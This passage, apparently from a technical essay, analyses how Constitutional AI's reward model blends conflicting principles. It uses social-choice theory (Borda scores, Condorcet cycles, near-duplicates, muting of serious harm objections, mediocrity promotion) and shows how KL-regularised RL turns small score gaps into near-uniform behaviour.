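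$$B(A) - B(B) = 0.1\,(w_A + w_B) - 0.4\,w_C = 0.1 - 0.5\,w_C$$

The lecture (A) gains a little on the friendly advice (B) from comparisons with A or B, and B gains a lot on A from comparisons with the prank response (C). The two effects balance when C makes up one fifth of the pool. A ranks first if C is rarer than that and B ranks first if C is more common, even though the five principles and their verdicts are the same in both cases.

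In Constitutional AI, the fine-tuned model produces both responses in every pair, so the pool consists of whatever that model tends to write. A constitution therefore does not determine a ranking by itself. Two developers using the same principles and feedback model could get opposite rankings of the lecture and the advice if only one of them started from a model that often proposes pranks.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a more extreme case, with users who have different preferences in place of principles. One alternative, c, is far more common than the other two, a and b, and most users strongly prefer it to both. Suppose each user assigns utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry model with the utilities multiplied by 5. For 95% of users, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.2 and b is worth 0. The other 5% value only b, at 1. In direct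 comparisons, a beats b about 69% of the time. Against c, however, b wins 5.6% of comparisons and a wins only 4.2%, because the 5% nearly always choose b over c. If c makes up more than about 93% of the pool, the comparisons with c outweigh the direct ones and b scores higher than a.

Gölz and colleagues explain that the model becomes less accurate on the rare pair, a and b, in order to predict the common pairs better. This does no harm if the policy can choose c, which is better than either, but it matters if the policy has to choose between a and b.

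Even the link with Borda scores is no longer guaranteed if some responses meet different rivals from others, because the proof used the same function $f$ for every response. Suppose the flatmate dataset compares A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 70%, made up of 40% against A and 100% against C, so a ranking by win rate would put B first. But without the third pair there is no loop, and the scores can fit both remaining averages. Leaving out that pair therefore reverses the ranking again, and the reward model places A above B, with C as far below as training allows.

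### Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues point out that when a language model answers the same question several times, its responses tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, and the number of variants of each kind depends partly on chance in sampling. A Borda ranking is sensitive to that number.

In the flatmate pool with equal shares for A, B and C, a developer could change the ranking by adding paraphrases of the lecture (A), with no new information about what any principle favours. If all versions of the lecture tie with one another and get the same labels against B and C as the original, then A and B have equal scores when the pool contains three versions in total and C makes up one fifth of it. With four versions, the lecture scores higher than the advice (B).

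Adding copies of B has the same effect. With four versions of the friendly advice, each version is still compared with the lecture, but the lecture now has more opponents that it beats 60% of the time. A response can therefore lose first place because the pool contains extra versions of it. Adding copies of C favours B instead.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard reward-model training with a penalty on large scores is not, in general, robust to near-duplicates. By their definition, training is robust if adding a near-copy of an existing response barely changes the scores of the other responses, and the copy and the original get almost the same score.

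The researchers also tested the effect with text. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris, then simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. The researchers built two preference datasets, one with additional near-duplicates, and trained neural networks on each to score the descriptions. Adding the near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art. Each description appeared in only one comparison, as it would in a typical training set, so the effect does not depend on comparing the same texts repeatedly.

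The researchers chose this case to demonstrate the problem. They expect ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" to fall less neatly into categories, and they do not estimate how often near-duplicates affect real training data.

Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Near-duplicates share the weight of a single response, while an unusual response counts for more. With this weighting, the average scores of the three topics in the Paris test were about the same with and without the duplicates. However, a developer must first decide how to measure the distance between two texts, which is difficult. A lecture and a friendly refusal may use many of the same words but differ in the tone that a principle is meant to judge.

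### One pair per prompt

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a score for each response that can be set independently, and a fixed pool of responses to compare against. Constitutional AI meets none of these assumptions, since it uses one label per prompt and computes the scores with a neural network.

If every response in the dataset had its own independent score, there would be no averaging. The reward model could fit each label exactly, because each response is compared with only one other and the comparisons form no loops. The score gap for the flatmate pair would depend entirely on which principle was drawn, so the reward model would have memorised a random result.

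The network averages conflicting labels only because it reuses its parameters across prompts. If it represents the flatmate question and the question about a thieving colleague similarly, a label for one changes its scores for the other, and the conflicting labels begin to cancel. The quality of the average depends on how many pairs the network represents similarly.

Suppose 10 of the 16 principles favour lectures for a group of similar prompts, and the labels are hard. A single label goes against the majority 37.5% of the time. Across 100 such pairs, the share of labels for lectures has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around the true 62.5%, so it falls below half less than 1% of the time. The share across only four pairs would be far less reliable. The equivalence between sampling and averaging therefore helps more with kinds of conflict that recur in the data than with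 unusual prompts.

When the reward model generalises this way, it ranks something closer to types of response than individual texts. The theorem then roughly suggests that a type of response gets a high score if it usually beats the other types the language model writes.

One is that the mix of answers changes from prompt to prompt. A request for revenge might produce lectures and friendly advice, while a request for a practical joke might produce friendly advice and pranks. Within each prompt, the two responses are independent samples from the same model, as the theorem requires. Across the whole dataset, however, lectures would rarely be compared with pranks, and the same kind of missing comparison reversed the ranking of A and B above. A network that uses the prompt to adjust its scores could reduce the problem, but the loss never directly compares a lecture for one prompt with a prank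 for another.

A network also cannot give every response whatever score would fit best, because its parameters link the scores together. This kind of restriction can break guarantees that hold when each score can be set independently. For example, a ranking by Borda score respects unanimity: if every principle prefers one response to another, and no principle's preferences form a cycle, the first response scores higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that unanimity can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response.

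Suppose an artificially simple reward model scores each response as a constant times its number of sentences, and a prompt has three responses of one, two and ten sentences. Every principle prefers the one-sentence answer to the two-sentence answer, because the second sentence is an insult. Every principle also prefers the ten-sentence answer, which is polite and thorough, to both. A positive constant ranks the ten-sentence answer correctly but gets the other pair wrong. The best fit is still positive, about 0.39 points per sentence, because the ten-sentence answer is much longer than the two it beats. The reward model then gives the insulting answer a 60% chance of beating the inoffensive one, although every principle prefers the inoffensive one.

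A real reward model uses many features and could learn to recognise an insult, but Halpern and colleagues note that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer reward models. The risk is greatest when a difference that matters to the principles has a small effect on the features and a more common difference pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. This could happen in Constitutional AI, which trains one reward model on both the harm labels and the human helpfulness labels. If the people who judged helpfulness usually preferred detailed answers, the parameters that reward detail could raise the score of a detailed response to a harmful request, even if all 16 principles favoured a shorter one.

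## Does averaging cancel principles, blur them or let the majority win?

Averaging can do all three. Principles that split evenly on a pair cancel out, and principles that agree but differ in strength blur into a preference weaker than the strongest one. With hard labels, the majority wins an uneven split. With soft labels, a confident minority can outweigh a less confident majority, but no label can exceed 1, so a very serious objection under one principle counts for little more than a moderately strong one.

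### Cancelling

In the flatmate example, labels of 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, so the lecture and the friendly answer get equal scores. They would also get equal scores if every label were 0.5 because no principle applied to the pair. Halpern and colleagues describe the same limitation in human data, where one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly divided between strong opposing views.

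Principles can cancel even when every pair has a clear majority. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem. Response A is frank, response B is warm, long and fairly honest, and response C is short, kind and vague. Three principles rank them as follows:

- Honesty: A, B, C
- Kindness: B, C, A
- Brevity: C, A, B

Two of the three principles prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With hard labels, each pair on its own would produce a score gap of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Together the three gaps run in a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. If the responses are equally common and a response ties with itself, each one has an average win rate of

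$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

The responses have equal Borda scores, so the reward model learns equal scores for them. It predicts a 50% preference for every pair, although the average label is 67%.

Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would not remove the cycle, because each response wins one contest and loses one. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which picks a response at random with probabilities chosen so that no other mixture beats it on average. Here it would pick each response a third of the time.

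As with the flatmate responses, the result depends on how common each response is in the pool. If C makes up half of the pool and A and B a quarter each, B comes first with a Borda score of 0.54, because it beats C, the most common response.

### Blurring

In this section, a principle's margin is the log-odds of its label. If two principles label the same response 0.95 and 0.6, their margins are 2.94 and 0.41, which average 1.67. The average label is 0.775, which has log-odds of only 1.24.

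The difference arises because the logistic function is steep near zero and flattens as the margin grows. Most of the first principle's extra strength lies in the flat part, where it barely changes the label. On a single pair, blurring never reverses a preference that all the principles share, because the average label lies between the lowest and the highest. It only makes the gap smaller than the average margin.

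Irrelevant principles can shrink the gap much further. If three of the 16 principles give a response a label of 0.9 and the other 13 give it 0.5, the average label is 0.575 and the gap is 0.30, compared with 2.2 for the three relevant principles alone. This case may be common with a varied constitution, since Buyl and colleagues found that each of their 21 principles gave no preference on more than half of the pairs. Averaging the margins instead would still give only 0.41, because 13 of them would be zero.

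### When the majority wins

On a single pair with hard labels, the larger group of principles wins, as in the 10 to 6 split, where the gap is 0.51. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) distinguishes this local behaviour of the Bradley-Terry loss from its Borda-like behaviour across a pool of responses.

With soft labels, the average can go against the majority of principles even on a single pair. If 10 principles give a response 0.55 and the other six give it 0.1, the average label is 0.38. That is a log-odds gap of 0.48 against the response that most of the principles narrowly favour.

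Unlike a majority of people, a majority of principles also depends for its size on how the developers wrote the list. Two of the original principles ask for a friendlier and a more cordial response, which are nearly the same instruction, so the random draw gives that instruction twice the weight of one that appears once. Most of the other principles are variations on avoiding harm, so a preference for less harm has a large majority before the feedback model is given any responses. The Constitutional AI team wrote the list in a fairly ad hoc way, so these weights don't reflect a considered judgement about which values matter most.

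### How averaging mutes a grave objection

Suppose a user has taken a sleeping tablet and asks whether they can drive home. Response X is warm and chatty, and recommends a strong coffee before setting off. Response Y is curt and tells the user not to drive. A harm principle favours Y by a margin of 4, and two principles about friendliness each favour X by a margin of 1. The labels for Y are 0.982, 0.269 and 0.269, so the average label is

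$$\frac{0.982+0.269+0.269}{3}\approx 0.507$$

The reward model scores Y only about 0.03 above X, although the average margin is 0.67 in Y's favour. The table shows what happens as the harm principle's margin changes while the friendliness principles stay the same.

| Harm principle's margin for Y | Its label | Average label | Fitted gap | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.423 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
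| 4 | 0.982 | 0.507 | +0.03 | +0.67 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.513 | +0.05 | +2.00 |
| 20 | almost exactly 1 | 0.513 | +0.05 | +6.00 |

Doubling the margin from 4 to 8 adds about 0.02 to the fitted gap. By then the label is almost at its maximum, so the gap cannot exceed about 0.05 however dangerous the advice is.

A third friendliness principle with the same margin would put the dangerous answer, X, first. The average label for Y would fall to 0.447 and the gap would become 0.21 in X's favour, although the average margin would still favour Y by 0.25. Even an unlimited margin for the harm principle would leave X ahead by 0.19. A principle can move its label at most 0.5 away from neutral, and a margin of 1 moves it by 0.231. A single principle can therefore outweigh two opposing principles with margins of 1, but not three.

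Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example with people, in which 70% of users prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the alternative by $M$ points. Standard reward modelling chooses the majority's option however large $M$ becomes, so the average loss per user can grow without limit.

They also derive a formula for the effect, assuming that users score responses by a weighted sum of features and that the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The reward model then learns a weighted average of the users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the probability that the user chooses the first response. This quantity is 0.25 when the user scores both responses equally, 0.20 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.018 when they differ by 4, so confident users get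 less weight.

For very strong preferences, the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the preference's strength, so weight times strength levels off at a fixed value. This matches the table, where the harm principle's influence stops growing but doesn't disappear. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that users with nearly certain choices are ignored in the limit.

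### Percentiles in place of scores

For hard labels, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved an identity that explains the muting across a whole pool of responses. Let $u(y,z)$ be the score that principle $z$ would give to response $y$, and let $F_z(s)$ be the share of the pool that the principle scores below $s$, with ties counted as half. Then the Borda score is

$$B(y)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{z=1}^{16}F_z\bigl(u(y,z)\bigr)$$

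Borda scoring converts each principle's scores to percentile ranks and averages them. Under a harm principle, the worst response in the pool gets the lowest rank whether it is slightly more harmful than the next-worst response or could get someone killed.

If a principle's scores follow a normal distribution, a response that moves from average to one standard deviation above it rises from the 50th to the 84th percentile. Moving from two to three standard deviations above average raises it only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. The same difference in score therefore counts for much more near the middle of the range than at the extremes.

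Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a company's chatbot that helps US high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the reward model learns to give this information a low score. This slightly improves the answers for the majority, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

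Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point from reading about the grant, while the other 20% are low-income students who gain 10 points. The information is worth 1.2 points to the average user, but it wins only 20% of comparisons. Its learned score is 1.39 below the alternative's, and the gap would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 points.

The analogy between low-income students and principles in a constitution is only partial, because the students have a claim to be heard and a principle is an instruction that developers can delete, reword or duplicate. But developers often include a principle to protect particular people, and reducing its influence can harm those people in the same way.

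### When the ranking survives

The expected utility of a response $y$, written $\bar u(y)$, is its average score over all the principles. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which the reward model still ranks responses by expected utility. Let $\epsilon(y)=u(y,z)-\bar u(y)$ be the deviation of the score under a randomly drawn principle $z$ from this average. Their Theorem 3.2 requires these deviations to be independent between responses and to follow the same distribution for every response. The theorem also requires that two responses' deviations can differ by only a small amount, which rules out some unusual distributions.

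The proof compares two responses, A and B, against the same rival. If A has a higher expected utility than B and both have the same distribution of departures from their expected utility, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third response, and A beats B more than half the time. Adding these probabilities gives A the higher Borda score.

The theorem implies, roughly, that averaging a constitution's principles is safe if they differ only by random noise. Real principles seem unlikely to meet this condition. A harm principle scores dangerous advice very differently from the average principle but scores a harmless answer about the same, so the distribution of differences from the average changes from one response to another. These differences also aren't independent, because a tone principle that gives one lecturing response a low score will probably give others low scores too.

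Even when the majority and the average agree on how to rank the responses, a reward model can rank them differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. A is worth 10 points under 60% of the hidden contexts and nothing under the rest, B is worth 3 points under 90% and 1 point under the rest, and C is always worth 2. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority agrees with that order on every pair. But the Borda scores are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model ranks B first, even though B's expected utility is less than half of A's.

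### Why comparisons alone cannot settle it

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that no method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from hard comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two responses and two equally likely contexts. In one version, response B scores 3 points above A in the first context and 1 point below A in the second, so B is 1 point better on average. In the other version, B scores 1 point above A and 3 points below, so B is 1 point worse on average. B wins exactly half of the comparisons in both versions, so a method given only the wins must return the same answer for both, which is wrong for at least one.

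Gölz and colleagues calculated how much average utility this ambiguity can cost. They use the same model of users as in their example in the previous section, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a general multiplier $\beta$ in place of 5, so $\beta$ is the largest score gap that any user can have between two responses. When each user makes one comparison, every possible method can end up with an average utility that is lower than the best available by a factor of

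$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta=5$ the factor is about 2.5. The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences and a large majority that is nearly indifferent. For example, 2.5% of users might value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's preferred response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but every comparison comes out almost exactly even. With many responses to choose from, a method can do no better than guess.

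Borda's rule has a weaker guarantee. Its worst-case factor is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most the square of the expression above, which is about 6.4 at $\beta=5$. Gölz and colleagues also found that the loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training limits how far the policy can move from its starting point.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) attribute that exponential growth to a mismatch between the model that produced the compared responses and the model from which policy training starts. They prove that when the two are the same, reinforcement learning from human feedback with a capped reward comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Constitutional AI comes close to this case for its harm labels, because policy training started from the same fine-tuned model that wrote the response pairs.

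Even the best possible guarantee weakens as the strongest preference grows. A harm principle with a margin of 8 implies a $\beta$ of at least 8, where the unavoidable worst-case loss is about fourfold. The result shows that diverse preferences don't usually ruin the average, but it does little to rule out cases where averaging mutes a single serious objection.

### Averaging log-odds instead

Soft labels contain information that hard comparisons lack. For the two versions of the proof above, the soft labels for B would be 0.95 and 0.27 in the first and 0.73 and 0.05 in the second. A developer could tell the versions apart if the labels are kept separate, but averaging them loses some of the information. Margins of 4, −1, −1 and −1 produce the same average label, about 0.45, as four margins of −0.21, although the average margin is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

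An alternative is to average the margins instead of the labels. For a pair with labels $q_1,\dots,q_{16}$, the two rules give

$$\Delta_{\text{prob}}=\log\frac{\bar q}{1-\bar q},\qquad \Delta_{\text{log-odds}}=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{z=1}^{16}\log\frac{q_z}{1-q_z}$$

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard methods learn the average score only if the two rules are approximately equal. They differ for the sleeping-tablet pair, where the average label is 0.507 but the label that matches the average margin is $\sigma(0.67)\approx 0.66$.

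Training on the average margin doesn't require the feedback model to judge every pair under every principle. With cross-entropy loss, randomly drawn labels average as probabilities, because the loss is linear in the label. With a squared-error loss, $(\Delta-m_z)^2$, where $m_z$ is the margin of the drawn principle, the expected loss is lowest when $\Delta$ equals the average margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when responses are scored one at a time, least-squares regression on the scores likewise recovers expected utility despite hidden context.

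Averaging margins also avoids the loops that make a Bradley-Terry model compromise. If each principle's margins are differences between scores, the averaged margins are differences between the averaged scores. The ranking then no longer depends on which rivals are in the pool. Shirali and colleagues prove a related result about combining the scores of different types of user. Comparisons reveal each type's scores only up to an arbitrary constant. Under mild conditions, the only rules whose ranking doesn't depend on these constants are weighted sums of the scores, possibly with a constant added. This excludes rules such as maximising the score of the worst-off type.

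However, averaging log-odds needs soft labels that are well calibrated under every principle, especially near 0 and 1. A label of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so a single hard label would decide the result. Calibration is also hard to check for labels just short of 0 or 1. A log-odds margin of 7 corresponds to about nine errors in 10,000 judgements and a margin of 8 to about three, so telling them apart would take many thousands of pairs with a known right answer for each principle. Bai and colleagues expected their labels to be well calibrated, but averaging log-odds would need much more precision than that implies.

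The clamping they applied after step-by-step reasoning would also discard most of the information about how strong each preference is. In the sleeping-tablet example, clamping turns the three labels into 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Because clamped labels behave much like a majority vote, the dangerous answer then scores about 0.13 higher under either rule.

Calibration would not fully solve the problem, because a calibrated label measures how likely one response is to be better, not how much better it is. A feedback model may assign a probability of 0.98 to "Kind regards" being more cordial than "Regards", but only 0.8 to one of two drug doses being the dangerous one, although a mistake there could be fatal. The average margin would then give more weight to the closing line of an email than to an overdose. The Bradley-Terry model of human choice assumes that the margin is the strength of the preference,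 but a language model's probabilities need not work that way.

Aouad and colleagues used a simulation to measure how far the two kinds of average diverge. They built 200 personas from detailed surveys of real people and asked GPT-4o mini for the probability that each persona would prefer one response to another, over 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They estimated each persona's utilities from these probabilities and treated the average utility as the correct answer. They generated binary choices from the personas and trained reward models on those choices. The standard method disagreed with the average utility on about 12% of pairs.

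Their own method, the sign estimator, disagreed on about 8%. It trains the reward model only to put each pair in the right order, not to predict the size of the majority. In theory, this recovers the ranking by average utility when preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. It would not let one serious objection outweigh three mild preferences, because that case is asymmetric. The personas were also fairly similar, with two personas' preferences on the same pair differing by 10 percentage points on average. The gap between the methods widened when the researchers exaggerated these differences, so 12% may be too low for principles that conflict sharply.

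### The case for muting extremes

Muting helps when the extreme label is wrong. Suppose 15 principles each favour a useful answer about headaches by a margin of 1. A sixteenth forbids professional advice, in wording so broad that the feedback model gives the answer a margin of −20. The average label is 0.685, so the useful answer still scores 0.78 higher. Averaging log-odds instead would give a margin of −0.31, and the one badly worded principle would override the other 15.

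With probability averaging, one principle out of 16 can move the average label by at most 1/16, or 6.25 percentage points. This limit is the same whether the principle is sound, fanatical or misread by the feedback model. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that underweighting extremes can be good or bad depending on the setting, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

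The choice between the rules therefore depends partly on whether the feedback model's extreme labels usually identify real dangers or usually come from misreadings. Muting them is harmful in the first case and a useful safeguard in the second. A developer who wants a harm principle to act as a veto would do better to specify that explicitly than to rely on extreme labels, because a rule that lets any principle veto a response also lets carelessly written principles do so.

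### Compromise or blandness?

Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that it can therefore favor bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

Shirali and colleagues call the effect "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with three equally common types of user who rate summaries of different lengths:

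| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average rating but the highest Borda score. When users choose by a Bradley-Terry model, it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time and its learned score is only about 0.013 higher, though training a policy can magnify small gaps. If every user always chose the summary they rated higher, the medium summary would win two thirds of its comparisons and its lead would grow to 0.69. In this example, hard labels therefore favour the medium summary much more strongly than soft labels do.

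Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely." They grouped the respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's score for each answer. Borda's rule put the third answer first, although every group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average score put "not at all likely" first, which was the first choice of Republicans and the second choice of people with no party leaning. A moderate change in how often each competing answer appeared was enough to change Borda's winner.

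Whether the medium summary is a bad result depends on the goal. It gives every user 1 point, while the long summary gives one type of user 4 points and the other two types nothing. Halpern and colleagues similarly compare a response worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the users and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first.

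Compromise seems easier to defend for principles about harm, because a response that is very bad under any one of them may be unacceptable whatever its other merits. Borda's rule doesn't guarantee that such a response loses, since a response can rank last under one principle and still win if it does well under the others. For principles about honesty or usefulness, blandness is a more serious problem. A polite, vague reply to a difficult question may rank near the middle under almost every principle, while a frank reply ranks first under some and last under others. One goal of Constitutional AI was to reduce evasive answers, but none of the original list's warnings about tone clearly applies to a courteous reply that says very little.

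## What happens when a policy is trained on the blended reward?

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest preference in the reward model into near-uniform behaviour. If 10 of 16 principles favour a response, a strongly optimised policy will give that response almost every time, and the other six principles will have almost no effect on its answers.

### From a score gap to a habit

Constitutional AI trains the policy to earn high scores, minus a penalty with weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so that a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. (In the previous section, $\beta$ stood for something else, the largest score gap a user can have.) For a given prompt, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

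$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(y)\bigr] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results sum to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

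$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\bigl[\log Z - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\bigr]$$

The policy has no effect on $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

On the 10 to 6 split, hard labels average 0.625 and the fitted score gap is 0.51. Training multiplies the odds of the favoured response over its rival by $e^{0.51\beta}$, which equals $(10/6)^\beta$. The factor is 1.67 at $\beta = 1$ and about 165 at $\beta = 10$. If the starting model wrote the two responses equally often, the trained policy would give the favoured one this share of the time:

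| Split of the 16 principles | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 7 | 56% | 62% | 78% | 93% |
| 10 to 6 | 63% | 74% | 93% | 99.4% |
| 13 to 3 | 81% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 1$ the shares match the split among the principles. As $\beta$ rises above 1, the policy increasingly favors the response that most principles prefer, and it becomes very sensitive to small changes in the constitution. At $\beta = 10$, rewording two principles so that a 9 to 7 split becomes 7 to 9 would cut a response's share from 93% to 7%.

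Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in the same way. In the flatmate example with three responses, the friendly advice scored 0.31 above the lecture, which was the majority's favourite. If the two responses started out equally likely, a policy trained at $\beta = 10$ would give the advice about 20 times as often as the lecture.

With the penalty weight that Bai and colleagues used, $\beta$ is 1,000, and the factor for a 10 to 6 split has more than 200 digits. A real policy may never reach the end point that the formula describes, because the algorithm changes the policy in small steps and developers stop after a limited number of them. But at that weight, the penalty alone would have done almost nothing to preserve a minority's share.

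### Why the penalty is weak protection

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the objective itself. The highest average reward always comes from giving only the top-scoring response, and the penalty counteracts that incentive without removing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every response that the starting model could produce. However, that probability can be so small that no user would ever see the response.

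The direction of the penalty also matters. The usual penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is small when a policy drops a response that the starting model gave, whereas the reversed penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, is very large. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compared the two by taking a model that could solve database-query problems in five styles, training it further with reinforcement learning and sampling 32 answers to each question. Most answers fell into a single style with the usual penalty, while the reversed penalty preserved much more of the variety. The styles were alternative ways to solve a problem, so the experiment did not test conflicting principles.

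The starting model also affects the result. If it wrote the favoured response in the 10 to 6 example only 20% of the time, the policy would give that response 29% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model cannot prevent this distortion. They sampled pairs of responses and found that the starting model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much less lopsided. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. This finding concerns individual texts, so a policy could still produce lectures and friendly advice in reasonable proportions, with different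 wording each time.

To remove the distortion, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, $-\log\pi(y)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, whatever the starting model was, and a 10 to 6 split stays at 62.5% to 37.5%. Applying the bonus directly ruined the text, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them. On a small model, OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) rose from about 7 to 2,344.

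The researchers then limited the bonus to responses that were reasonably probable under the starting model. With this limit, the divergence between each policy and its reward model's preferences fell from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 on the larger Llama-2-7B. Even a perfect match would only reproduce the reward model's preferences, which can differ from those of the principles, as in the flatmate example.

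### Where to draw the principle

Constitutional AI draws its principles at random only while the developers are labelling the data, so the finished assistant does not apply each principle in proportion to how often it was drawn. The policy learns only from the blended scores, just as it would if the developers had trained the reward model on the average of all 16 labels.

To preserve the proportions, developers would have to draw a principle each time the finished model answers. They could train a separate policy for each principle, or one policy that receives the drawn principle with the prompt. The table compares the three procedures on the 10 to 6 split, assuming an equal start, $\beta = 10$ and, in the last row, policies that always follow their own principle.

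| Procedure | Majority's response | Minority's response |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a principle for each label | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Train on the average of all 16 labels | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Draw a principle for each answer | 62.5% | 37.5% |

When a principle is drawn for each answer, strong optimisation makes each policy follow its own principle more closely. It doesn't change the proportions, so it no longer suppresses the minority.

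Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship because it picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model already behaves somewhat like a random dictatorship among the people who wrote its training text, with more weight for those who wrote more.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can reproduce random dictatorship from pairwise preferences alone. Suppose eight principles rank three responses A, B, C and the other eight rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 8 to 8, and B is no principle's favourite. If the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B instead, every pair still splits 8 to 8, but B is the favourite of half the principles. The percentages are identical in both cases, so they can't determine whether the policy should ever give B.

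This is a serious obstacle with human voters, whose full rankings are usually unknown. It matters less for a constitution, because developers can ask the feedback model to judge as many pairs as they like under any one principle. They only need to record which principle produced each label.

Kim and colleagues also offer an approximation for cases where only the percentages are available. They take each response's worst result against any rival, which is an upper limit on the share of voters who could rank it first, and make the policy's probabilities proportional to these limits. In the flatmate example, the worst results are 60% for the lecture, 40% for the friendly advice and 0% for the prank. The policy would therefore give the lecture 60% of the time and the advice 40%, which exactly matches the principles' first choices.

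The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided how often the policy picks each film by the share of people who rank it first, and took the lowest ratio. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the policy never picks some people's favourite. Standard reward learning scored 0, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time. The new method scored 0.49, but its choices beat a random film only 60% of the time.

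Kim and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to name a favourite colour from 10 options. The ratio was only 0.09, so at least one group's favourite appeared far less often than it should have. A standard method that trains the policy directly on comparisons scored 0.00. With more ordinary prompts, the advantage was clear for disagreements about style (0.50 against 0.38) but slight for disagreements about level of expertise (0.14 against 0.13). They attribute the weaker results partly to noise from the language model that sorted the answers into groups.

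Proportional behaviour has a serious drawback when the principles concern safety. Two of the original 16 ask only for a friendlier or more cordial response. If the assistant drew one principle at random for each answer, then for one answer in eight it would have no instruction that favours refusing to help with hacking.

### Learning from comparisons without a score

Another group of methods trains the policy on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to one score per response. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of principles that prefer $y$ to $y'$. A maximal lottery is the mixture of responses that solves

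$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\bigl[P(y\succ y')\bigr]$$

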